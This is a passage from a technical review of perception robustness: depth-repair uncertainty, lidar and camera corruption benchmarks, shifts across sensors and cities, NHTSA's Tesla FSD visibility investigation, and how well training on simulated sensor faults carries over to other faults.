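λ₁E/U² + λ₂ log U,

where E combines the depth error with errors in the slope of the surface. The first term penalises low uncertainty where the error is large, and the second stops the network from being uncertain everywhere. With the values the researchers used, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2, the minimum is at U = √(5E). A pixel with four times the error should therefore get twice the uncertainty.

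To test the maps, the researchers removed the most uncertain pixels first and checked how quickly the average error fell. On simulated images like those in training, this achieved about 70% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would have given. A version trained with squared errors achieved only about 5%. The maps also worked on unfamiliar data from HAMMER, TransCG and ROBI, where the gap to a perfect ordering was about 3% of the average error, roughly the same as on the simulated images.

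Ranking pixels by likely error is easier than estimating how large each error is. Cao and colleagues rescaled the uncertainties using the training data, which made them match the actual errors better on seven of the eight test datasets but worse on GraspNet-Trans, whose simulated scenes contain many transparent objects. On that dataset, using the uncertainty map during refinement also raised the average depth error, from 5.5% with a constant map to 7.0%. Wrong sensor readings, rather than missing ones, accounted for 77.5% of this increase.

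The researchers also tested the maps on a real robot arm with a stereo camera, using 20 cluttered scenes of five objects each. The robot succeeded in 54% of grasps with raw depth and 77% with repaired depth. They then made the robot favour grasps where the uncertainty was low, which had improved results in simulation. On the real robot, success fell to 70%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. In one failure, the most certain depth was near the edge of an object, so the robot gripped it off-centre and the grasp was unstable.

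## Obstacle detection in vehicles when sensors or places change

An obstacle detector in a vehicle outputs a list of objects instead of a depth map, so a change in its input can make a whole car or pedestrian disappear from the list. Researchers usually test for this by degrading clean recordings with software. Recordings from a different lidar or city are a harder test, and some networks that perform well on the artificially degraded recordings fail almost completely on them.

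### From sensor readings to boxes

A lidar scan is a list of points, each with a position and usually the strength of the return. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses two common detection networks. PointRCNN keeps a sample of the points and gathers a limited number of neighbours around each one. SECOND divides space into small cells, called voxels, and skips the empty ones. Both networks convert each group of points into features, which are numbers that describe the local shape. The detection head, the last part of the network, then turns the features into boxes around detected objects and gives each box a confidence score.

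A camera-lidar detector also extracts features from camera images. BEVFusion, which many newer systems build on, places the features from both sensors on one overhead grid of the surroundings, then merges them. The lidar contributes accurate distances, and the cameras help identify what is there.

A changed input can cause errors at any of these stages. Suppose a person 1.7 m tall stands 20 m from a lidar whose beams are 0.4° apart. About 12 beams hit the person. If the beams are 1.3° apart, only about four do, and the features that the network learned for people may no longer fit. Snowflakes and light from other lidars add points where there is no object. During merging, corrupted features from one sensor can interfere with good features from the other, according to *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026).

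Software normally discards boxes with low confidence. If corruption lowers the confidence of a box around a real pedestrian below the cut-off, the planning software receives a list that omits the pedestrian, with no sign that anything is missing.

### How researchers build a corruption benchmark

A corruption benchmark is a test set made by applying artificial degradations to clean data. The correct answers stay the same, so nobody has to label the objects again. Robo3D, a widely used benchmark from 2023, applies eight corruptions to lidar recordings:

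- Fog, wet ground and snow change how the laser light travels and reflects.
- Motion blur shifts the points, as vibration would, and "beam missing" removes some of the beams.
- Crosstalk adds false points, as interference from another lidar would.
- Incomplete echo deletes some of the returns.
- Cross-sensor imitates a different lidar, typically one with fewer beams.

None of the eight reproduces range aliasing, pile-up from sunlight, or the glare that older driving datasets also lack. Crosstalk is the closest to the sensor failures described in the earlier sections.

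Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, used similar methods to corrupt both lidar and camera data from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Each corruption has three levels of severity:

| Corruption | What changes | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow | Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |
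| Cross-sensor | Lidar beams removed | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Incomplete echo | Proportion of readings dropped | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Camera crash | Camera views removed | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The fog and snow come from physical simulators. The snow simulator treats flakes as opaque spheres and calculates how wet surfaces reflect the laser. These are forward models, as in the earlier sections, but they start from an existing scan, so they cannot restore a return that the original lidar failed to record.

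### An error measure that can reverse a ranking

*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) used Robo3D to test networks that give every lidar point a class, such as "car" or "road". The score for each class is the number of points correctly given its label, divided by the number of points that belong to the class or were given its label. The mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of these scores, and a perfect result is 100%.

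Robo3D compares each network's errors with those of a baseline network, here Minkowski. For corruption i, the corruption error is

CE_i = Σ(1 − A_i,l) / Σ(1 − B_i,l),

where A_i,l is the tested network's mIoU at severity l, B_i,l is the baseline's, and both sums run over the three severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages CE_i over the eight corruptions. The baseline scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

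On the corrupted version of nuScenes, a network called HARP-NeXt had a higher average mIoU than Minkowski (59.9% against 56.4%), but its mCE of 105.7% ranks it as less robust. The rankings differ because motion blur barely affected Minkowski. As mCE measures it, HARP-NeXt made about 2.4 times as many errors as Minkowski under motion blur, and that ratio dominates the average. Without motion blur, HARP-NeXt's mCE would be 86%.

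The same two networks, retrained on another dataset, changed places:

| mIoU under corruption | Minkowski | HARP-NeXt |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, motion blur | 73.4% | 34.9% |
| nuScenes, crosstalk | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| SemanticKITTI, motion blur | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| SemanticKITTI, crosstalk | 58.3% | 43.8% |

SemanticKITTI comes from a 64-beam lidar with denser points, which Abou Haidar and colleagues suggest makes networks depend more on fine geometric detail. For both designs, robustness to motion blur or crosstalk depended on the dataset. An engineer who chose a network based on the nuScenes results could have picked the wrong one for a vehicle with the 64-beam lidar.

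Averages over classes can hide a dangerous weakness even on clean data. FRNet had the highest mIoU on SemanticKITTI, 66.0%, across all the detailed classes. With these merged into seven broad groups, it scored only 55.6% on pedestrians and riders, compared with 83.5% for Minkowski.

### Accuracy on clean data and under corruption

Liu and colleagues tested six camera-lidar detectors on 16 corruptions. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. The last column below shows the average score under corruption, which is the clean score multiplied by the share retained.

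| Detector | Clean score | Share retained under corruption | Average score under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% | 44.0 |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% | 40.8 |

The researchers concluded that clean accuracy does not correlate strongly with robustness. BEVFusion ranked fourth on clean data and last under corruption, while CMT rose from third to first. Clean scores were still somewhat informative, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the share retained, but six detectors are too few to estimate this precisely. The clean scores also lie within five points of each other, so they do little to distinguish the detectors.

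The share of accuracy a network retains under corruption can be a misleading measure of how well it performs. Liu and colleagues also tested four networks that map lane lines and road edges. HIMap, the most accurate on clean data, retained the smallest share of its accuracy (50.3%), while MapTR, the least accurate, retained the largest (55.9%). HIMap was still more accurate under corruption, averaging 37.4% against MapTR's 34.9%, because its accuracy on clean data was so much higher.

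### One fault or two

Losing camera views, losing camera frames or dropping lidar echoes had minimal effects on the six detectors when each fault occurred alone, presumably because the other sensor compensated. When Liu and colleagues combined dropped echoes with either camera fault, performance fell substantially. Removing lidar beams was harmful even on its own, and it was among the worst corruptions when combined with a camera fault.

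Ding and colleagues measured the same effect for weather and blur. On clean nuScenes data, BEVFusion had a mean average precision (mAP) of 68.5%. A detector's mAP is higher when it finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. The table gives the loss in percentage points under heavy corruption.

| Heavy corruption | Lidar only | Cameras only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
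| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 17.7 |

In every row, the loss with both sensors corrupted is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. Real fog reaches the lidar and the cameras at the same time, so a test that corrupts only one sensor will underestimate the harm. Developers following ISO 21448 are expected to look for this kind of combined weakness.

Performance can also drop suddenly as conditions worsen. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the detectors remained stable in light and moderate fog but got much worse when visibility fell from 150 m to 50 m. A developer who tested only up to moderate fog would have missed this drop.

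### Training on the corruptions in the test

A network can fail on corrupted data because the information it needs is gone, or because enough information remains but the network has not learned to use it. Ding and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to distinguish these cases, removing part of the lidar's field of view but leaving all six cameras working. BEVFusion kept 45% of its clean mAP when the lidar covered half the circle, 32% when it covered a third, and 24% when it covered a quarter. Its accuracy fell almost in proportion to the lidar's coverage, as if it could not find objects with the cameras alone.

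When Ding and colleagues trained their own network on lidar scans with a restricted field of view, its mAP on scans covering a third of the circle was 45.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on complete scans. The camera images contained useful information, but training with lidar always available did little to make the network use it.

Training on corrupted data helps, but it changes what a benchmark measures. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an average precision of 86.7% for cars in simulated fog and snow, compared with 62.6% for an earlier detector. Before training the detector, they trained its image encoder to reconstruct clean driving photographs from corrupted ones, using all the corruption types in the benchmark, so the encoder had already seen the simulated weather. The 24-point gap shows how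 much the whole system improved on the earlier one in conditions its encoder had been trained on. Real fog could differ from both the training and the test images.

Han and colleagues paired each clean training scan with a corrupted copy that had missing points, extra points, noise in the positions, random clutter, rain or snow. They ran seven existing detectors on both versions and ordered the training data from the pairs whose detections changed least to those whose detections changed most. Average precision under corruption rose by 4.0 percentage points across two detectors, two datasets and three classes of object, even though they also shrank the networks to save time and memory.

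### A new lidar and a new city

Abou Haidar and colleagues then tested the segmentation networks, without further training, on ParisLuco3D, a set of recordings from Paris. The Paris lidar was a Velodyne HDL-32E, the model used for nuScenes. SemanticKITTI was recorded with the HDL-64E, which has more beams and a different field of view. The researchers could therefore test a change of city with the same lidar model, and a change of both city and lidar.

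Their results also provide a rough check on simulation, because Robo3D's cross-sensor corruption is meant to predict the effect of changing the lidar. The first two columns of numbers below are for networks trained on SemanticKITTI.

| Network | Simulated lidar change | Real change of lidar and city | Same lidar, new city (trained on nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 46.1% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
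| SPVCNN | 46.0% | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Cylinder3D | 46.2% | 25.5% | 17.1% |
| KPConv | 53.9% | 22.1% | 11.4% |
| HARP-NeXt | 50.6% | 18.8% | 28.7% |
| FRNet | 51.1% | 3.4% | 28.5% |
| CENet | 45.8% | 2.9% | 31.6% |

The networks' ranking under the simulated change was almost unrelated to their ranking on the real recordings from Paris, with a rank correlation of about −0.1 between the first two columns of figures. FRNet, for example, ranked second in the simulation but second to last in Paris.

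The city, the weather and the labelling changed along with the lidar, so this comparison does not test the simulator in isolation. Some of the Paris recordings include rain, with water on the road and pedestrians under umbrellas. But FRNet and CENet scored about 30% in Paris when trained on data from the same lidar, so the new city alone is unlikely to explain scores near 3%.

A plausible reason is that CENet and FRNet turn each scan into a flat picture, called a range image. If each beam fills one row, the person in the earlier example is 12 rows tall with one lidar and four rows tall with the other. Minkowski uses voxels, whose size is fixed in metres, so the person stays 1.7 m tall and only the number of points changes. Deleting beams in software tests the loss of points, but the remaining beams keep their original angles. Abou Haidar and colleagues likewise suspect that CENet and FRNet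 overfitted the patterns in their training range images.

Even with the same lidar, Minkowski's mIoU fell from 73.5% on nuScenes to 32.5% in Paris. The average exaggerates the drop for common objects, because every class counts equally and all the networks scored zero on trailers. In Paris, Minkowski still scored 78.1% on cars, but only 51.7% on pedestrians and 0.4% on bicycles. Sensor equations could not have predicted these figures, which depend on what the streets contain and how the training data represented it.

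### Cars of a different size

A detector can also fail in a new country even when the lidar measures every point correctly. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Yan Wang and colleagues (2020) found that differences in car size were the main obstacle to moving detectors between driving datasets.

Suppose cars are typically 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide in the training country, and 4.8 m by 1.9 m in the new one. The lidar usually hits only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from its training data. If it draws a 3.9 m by 1.6 m box inside the true outline, the two overlap by 6.24/9.12, or 68%, when seen from above. A benchmark that requires 70% overlap counts this as a miss, even though the detector found the car. On the road, the consequences depend on which end of the box is wrong. A box that starts at the correct rear bumper and ends 90 cm short of the front bumper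 matters little to a vehicle behind, but it could matter to one merging in front.

This is largely a prior shift, because large cars are more common in one country than in the other. Wang and colleagues closed much of the gap with a simple correction based on the average car size in the new place, which does not require labeling every car there.

The Paris results are newer, but they do not test this correction, because segmentation networks label points and do not estimate box sizes. They do suggest that car size is only one of many differences between places, since correcting for average dimensions would not fix the score of 0.4% on bicycles.

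### Crashes in sun glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, after reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the software was on. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

FSD relies only on cameras, so this is not a case of lidar failure. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. Investigators are examining whether that software failed to give a warning when it should have, which would be a silent failure in the terms of the earlier sections.

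NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first phase on 18 March 2026, when the count had risen to nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

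The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document, which has the same title as the closing one, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists six more incidents for review. It raises concerns about the warning system both as first released and after a later update. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

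NHTSA has not established why the warnings failed. Glare or fog may have removed the necessary information from the images. The training data may have included too few examples of such conditions. Tesla may also have set the threshold for a warning too high, perhaps to avoid false alarms. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect objects in fog and glare, how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data, where Tesla set the thresholds, and what it changed to reduce unnecessary braking.

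The letter still refers to an "alleged defect". It also says that drivers may not have realised that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asked why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The number of crashes does not give a crash rate. NHTSA asked for the distance driven with FSD each month, and believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the July letter, NHTSA asked for a technical description and test results.

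On 6 August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions, including those on the crash records and the changes to the warning system. The deadline for the question about training data remained 12 August. The investigation was still open then, and there appears to have been no recall or closure by early December.

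## Whether sensor failures predict the failures of learned perception

The argument for using sensor failures as a model for network failures rests on an analogy. ToF sensors and neural networks both receive inputs that fit more than one scene. The sensor's distance formula resolves the ambiguity with fixed assumptions, while a network resolves it based on what was common in its training data. Both can still produce plausible answers when they settle on the wrong scene. If network failures fall into the same categories as sensor failures, engineers could use the simpler sensor to help diagnose the network.

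The comparison and the matching below are inferred from the physics and from the definitions of distribution shift, and are not published findings. Published experiments do bear on the practical question of whether preparing a system for known failures also helps with unknown ones.

### Three questions to ask of a failure

| Question | Range ambiguity | Multipath | Ambient light |
|---|---|---|---|
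| Can software recover the true answer from the input? | One frequency gives a list of candidates. Several give the distance, within the combined range | Not from one pixel at one frequency, but often from several frequencies or the surrounding pixels | Yes while the light only adds noise, partly under pile-up, and not once every charge store is full |
| Does the error leave a trace in the input? | At one frequency, at most a weak signal. With several, they disagree within the combined range | None at one frequency. With several, they disagree, except for mirrors and very short detours | Usually: unsteady readings, full charge stores or a raised histogram floor |
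| Does more data of the same kind average it out? | No | No | Yes for noise, no for saturation and pile-up |

The remedy depends on whether the input still contains enough information to determine the correct answer. If it doesn't, more training can't recover the answer and the robot needs another measurement. If it does but the network gets the answer wrong, better training data can help, as Ding and colleagues found when they trained on restricted lidar scans. If the failure leaves a detectable trace, the system can slow down or stop even if it can't correct the error.

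For a network, more data of the same kind can mean more frames of the same scene or more training examples from the old conditions. If a network places an empty table too far away, more frames do not help, because each one contains the same misleading clues. More training examples from small rooms make a network more accurate in small rooms, but they do not show how far away the walls of a hall are. In this respect, distribution shift usually resembles wrapping and multipath more than noise.

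### Range ambiguity and prior shift

Suppose a 60 MHz sensor reads 0.5 m. The surface could be at 0.5, 3.0, 5.5 or 8.0 m, ignoring anything farther away. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each distance d after a measurement x:

P(d|x) = P(x|d)·P(d) / Σ P(x|d′)·P(d′)

The sum runs over all four candidates. They all produce the same phase, so only the signal strength and P(d) can distinguish them. P(d) is how often surfaces with this phase occur at each distance.

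In this example, a surface at 8.0 m is six times as likely to produce the weak signal as one at 3.0 m, and a surface at 0.5 m practically cannot produce it. A network learns how often each distance occurs in small rooms, and then a robot uses the network in a hall.

| Distance | Frequency in small rooms | Relative fit to the signal | Network's probability | Frequency in the hall | Correct probability in the hall |
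|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 30% | 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3.0 m | 60% | 1 | 65% | 18% | 4% |
| 5.5 m | 9% | 3 | 29% | 30% | 22% |
| 8.0 m | 1% | 6 | 6% | 50% | 74% |

The network outputs 3.0 m with 65% confidence. That was the best estimate in the small rooms, but in the hall it is right only 4% of the time. The signal fit 8.0 m better, but not by enough to outweigh how rare such distances were in training.

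An engineer who knows both sets of frequencies can correct this without retraining. The engineer multiplies each of the network's probabilities by the new frequency divided by the old one, a factor of 50 for 8.0 m and 0.3 for 3.0 m, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the last column. The correction for average car size in a new country works on a similar principle.

The match is weaker in two cases. If the small rooms had no surfaces at 8.0 m, the network may give that distance a probability of zero, and multiplying by a correction factor leaves it at zero. The correction also assumes that a surface at a given distance looks the same in both buildings. This is reasonable for a single pixel, but if the network takes in the whole image, its input includes the surroundings, and a wall 8 m away in a hall has different surroundings from one in a small room. P(x|d) then changes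 along with P(d), so the shift is not purely a prior shift.

### Multipath and concept shift

In the earlier multipath example, the sensor measured a surface at 2.0 m as 2.22 m away at 20 MHz because of light from a second path. In an open room, the same reading would come from a surface at 2.22 m. Suppose a warehouse owner paints black walls white. The walls don't move, but more light bounces between them, so their readings grow longer. This is concept shift under Moreno-Torres and colleagues' definition, because P(x|y) changes while P(y) does not. A network that processes each pixel separately would be wrong by 22 cm, and that pixel's phase would not reveal the error.

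If the network also receives the 60 MHz reading, the same coat of paint causes something closer to covariate shift. The input is then the pair 2.22 m and 2.09 m, which a single surface cannot produce. Such pairs may be rare in data from the black walls, but what they imply about the distance need not change when the walls are repainted.

A short formula shows why. Let z be a fact that is missing from the input, such as whether the pixel lies in a corner. Then

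P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z)·P(z|x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose 5% of the pixels that read 2.22 m in training lay in corners like the one above, and 60% do after the move to a new building. The best answer changes from 2.22 m to 2.0 m, although the physics in P(y|x,z) is the same. If the engineer adds z to the input, the relation that the network has to learn stays fixed.

Wrapping fits the same formula, with the wrap count as z. Prior shift and concept shift can therefore both arise when the distribution of an unobserved variable changes. Wrapping and multipath still differ in that an engineer can list every possible wrap but not every possible multipath error.

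The kind of shift therefore depends on both what the network receives and what has changed in the world. Before collecting more training data, an engineer should check whether another input would help the network tell the cases apart. Schelling and colleagues suggest giving ToF networks the sensor's properties as additional inputs, which would do this for a change of modulation frequency. A mirror is harder, because every frequency gives the same wrong distance. The network would need a colour image showing the mirror's frame, or another kind of sensor.

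### Ambient light, noise and lost information

Moderate sunlight makes the inputs noisier but leaves the average reading correct. It can still change the best distance estimate for a given reading, so it is not always a simple case of covariate shift. Suppose a network combines each pixel's distance with an estimate from its neighbours that is typically off by 5 cm. If the pixel's own noise is 1 cm, the best weight on the pixel is 25/(25 + 1), or 96%. If sunlight raises the noise to 10 cm, the best weight is 25/(25 + 100), or 20%. A network that keeps its old weight has a typical error of 9.6 cm, more than twice the 4.5 cm it could achieve. The offset B from the four-sample formula measures the background light, so supplying B as an input would let the network learn when to change the weight.

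Stronger light first causes bias and then removes all information about distance. Once all four charge stores are full, every distance produces the same four samples. Bayes' rule then returns the frequencies from training, whatever is in front of the sensor. The standard kinds of shift specify which probabilities change but not how much information the input still contains, so the sensor comparison adds to the usual classification by including this loss. How much information the camera images still contained is also an open question in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

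However, the comparison can mislead engineers into expecting the same warnings from learned perception. In raw ToF readings, growing noise shows that sunlight is becoming a problem. A network trained to remove noise may output a smooth surface in the same conditions, which hides the warning without correcting the error. To preserve the warning, the system has to monitor the raw readings as well as the network's output.

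### A walking robot trained with a faulty map

A policy is a program, often a neural network, that chooses a robot's actions. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained one for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that maps ground height using lidar or stereo cameras. The policy takes in 52 heights around each foot. It also receives measurements of the robot's joints and body movement, which reveal the ground's true height once a foot has landed.

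The researchers trained the policy in simulation. A teacher policy first learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions and reconstruct the true terrain from faulty heights. The researchers did not simulate how a sensor produces such faults. They shifted the sampling points sideways and altered the heights directly, under three conditions:

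- 60% of training runs had the ordinary errors of a good map.
- 30% had large offsets, such as those that occur when the robot misjudges its position or the ground is soft.
- 10% had so much noise that the map was useless.

The student combines its sources of information using

b = g(b′) + α·e,

where e is the information from the height map and b′ is a preliminary estimate from all the inputs and the network's memory. The learned function g converts that estimate to the right form, and α controls how much of e passes through. Each element of α lies between 0 and 1, so the network can use the map when it is reliable and suppress it when it is not.

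The robot ANYmal did not fall in any of the outdoor and underground deployments that Miki and colleagues report. It completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggested for people. On the hike and in other tests, its maps were often wrong. Snow left the map empty, a shiny metal floor appeared as a trench, and overhanging branches looked like tall obstacles. The simulator modeled none of these causes, but it included their effects, wrong or missing heights. When the researchers covered the sensors, the robot still climbed stairs by feel.

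These results support preparing for a short list of effects, but they do not show how much the preparation helped, because Miki and colleagues did not field-test the same policy trained without simulated faults. An earlier policy without any vision was already robust, although it walked at only 0.6 m/s on flat ground, half the speed of the new one. Much of the robustness may therefore come from feeling the ground through the legs, which an obstacle detector in a car cannot do.

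The robot's remaining weaknesses fit this explanation. It walked towards a clear acrylic block as if the floor were flat and corrected its estimate only when a foot hit the block. At a cliff edge, where the sensors cannot detect the ground below, the policy treats the surface as continuous. The researchers warn that the robot might step off and fall before touch could correct the error.

### When a robot learns to ignore its depth camera

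Training with faults can also teach a policy to stop using the sensor. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed tested this on a simulated robot arm with a wrist camera in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026). They measured a real stereo camera and found only 0.19 mm of depth noise at the arm's usual working distance, but 16.4% of the pixels had no depth. They then added noise and holes separately to perfect simulated depth. Each policy received colour images, depth and a validity mask marking the missing pixels.

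The table shows how depth changed the success rate for picking up a cube, in percentage points, compared with colour alone. Each column is a version of the policy with a different image-processing network. With colour alone, the three versions succeeded in 48%, 76% and 69% of attempts.

| Depth input | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured noise, no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 |
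| 20 times the noise, no holes | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 |
| Measured noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Holes filled and marked as valid | +7.1 | +7.4 | +10.6 |
| Trained without holes, used with them | −4.1 | −14.2 | −27.1 |

Noise in the depth images did little harm, but holes as frequent as the real camera's removed the benefit of depth. Giving the trained policies depth from a different scene lowered the success of those trained without holes by 8 to 33 points, but hardly affected those trained with holes, which had learned to rely on colour. Giving the latter complete depth after training did not help.

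The last row comes closest to testing a listed fault against an unlisted one. Training with the camera's noise did not prepare these policies for holes. Two of the three did much worse than a policy that had never received depth. But the noise was very weak, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from training with larger errors.

These results suggest that a flagged error is not always safer than a silent one. The mask correctly identified the missing pixels, but in these policies it also reduced the use of the good ones. Filling the holes from the nearest valid pixel and marking them as valid restored most of the benefit. On a real robot, as Rasool and colleagues acknowledge, this could place a false surface on the object the arm is about to grasp.

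Miki and colleagues' policy learned to use a faulty map selectively, perhaps because most of its training runs had good maps and its feet could confirm the heights. Rasool and colleagues put holes in every training frame and always supplied colour images, so their model could easily ignore depth. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, developers should vary the severity of simulated faults and include runs without any.

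### Learning the faults of real cameras

The usual alternative to inventing faults is to copy them from real cameras. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation as in Simulation*, recorded over 170,000 pairs of colour and depth images with seven cameras. For each camera, they trained one network to predict which pixels would be missing and another to predict errors in the remaining depths. They used these networks to add realistic faults to simulated scenes, then trained a Camera Depth Model (CDM) to remove the faults. Cao and colleagues compared these CDMs with UA-Depth.

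A CDM cleans the real camera's depth before the policy receives it, so the policy can train on perfect simulated depth. *RealD²iff* (2025) instead makes simulated depth look like a real camera's before the policy trains on it.

Liu and colleagues tested CDMs on a real robot arm. In the kitchen task, the robot had to put a bowl in a microwave and close the glass door. In the canteen task, it had to put away a fork, empty a plate and put the plate away. Each entry is the number of complete successes in 30 attempts.

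| Depth given to the policy | Kitchen, stereo camera | Canteen, stereo camera | Kitchen, direct ToF camera | Canteen, direct ToF camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw depth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two general repair networks | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CDM for the other camera | 14 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| CDM for the same camera | 26 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

A CDM for the wrong camera was usually better than a general repair network, so some of what it had learned carried over between stereo and ToF. But a CDM for the right camera succeeded at least about twice as often. In the canteen task with the stereo camera, the robot with the wrong CDM picked up the fork every time but never the plate.

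An accuracy test on still stereo images from the HAMMER dataset had suggested the opposite, with a mean error of 1.8 cm for the ToF camera's CDM and 2.6 cm for the stereo camera's own CDM. Liu and colleagues therefore could not have used that test to choose the best model for the robot. The test scenes differed from the robot's, and a model with a small average error can still have a large error on a thin plate.

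### Whether robustness carries over between corruptions

Larger experiments on transfer use photographs instead of depth maps. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on distorted photographs from 16 categories. The classifiers outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But a classifier trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

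Training classifiers on more kinds of distortion did not prepare them for one they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on eight kinds of image and left out one kind of noise. The classifiers did well on all eight but were right on 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and a classifier trained on that noise was right over 70% of the time.

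Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated when training on altered images does carry over. They used a network's internal features to measure the distance between the training alterations and a test corruption:

D = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

Here f(a) is the average effect of one training alteration on the features, f̄(c) is the average effect of the corruption, and the minimum selects the alteration closest to the corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when D was smaller (rank correlation above 0.6). An alteration's appearance mattered more than its cause. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph helped with motion blur because the result looks blurred.

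Mintun and colleagues built a new test from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark. Ordinary training gave about the same error on both tests, so the new one was no harder overall. Every augmentation method they tried did worse on it, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new test. A broader combination of methods reduced it by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and by 9.4 on the new test. Mintun and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of the training images had to resemble a corruption to reduce the error on it, so adding many different effects to a training set may do little harm.

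A different test is whether robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to ordinary changes in the world. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 classifiers. They defined effective robustness as

ρ = A₂ − β(A₁),

where A₁ is accuracy on the standard test, A₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β(A₁) is the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same A₁. This prevents a model from appearing robust merely because it is more accurate everywhere. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs of the same categories. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, and even then the gains were small and inconsistent.

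Newer results are mixed. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), training on blur barely changed accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa. *DARA* (2026), a method for recognising individual animals, improved results on four datasets under corruptions absent from its training. In *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026), which combines sound and video, every method lost accuracy when trained with missing data and tested with noise. The method that lost the least estimates how reliable each input is, similar to ANYmal's control over its height map.

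The experiments suggest that preparing for one sensor fault helps with another when both have similar effects on the input. A list of effects, such as offset heights and missing pixels, should therefore be more useful than a list of causes, such as snow and glass. Wrapping, multipath and sunlight provide a varied set of effects to start from, but they affect depth so differently that training on two of them may not help with the third. None of these experiments tested this. A direct test would be to train a network on simulated wrapping and sunlight and then measure its errors in corners, where multipath occurs.

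### Objections to the comparison

An engineer can calculate many of a sensor's errors from its forward model, but no equation predicts which scenes will make a trained network fail. This difference limits how much the comparison can predict, but it is not absolute. Liu and colleagues learned their cameras' faults from data because the details of each device's hardware and software are hard to model. Photographs also have a forward model, which explains the scale errors behind most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues found. The comparison is therefore most useful when a network inherits a known ambiguity from its sensor.

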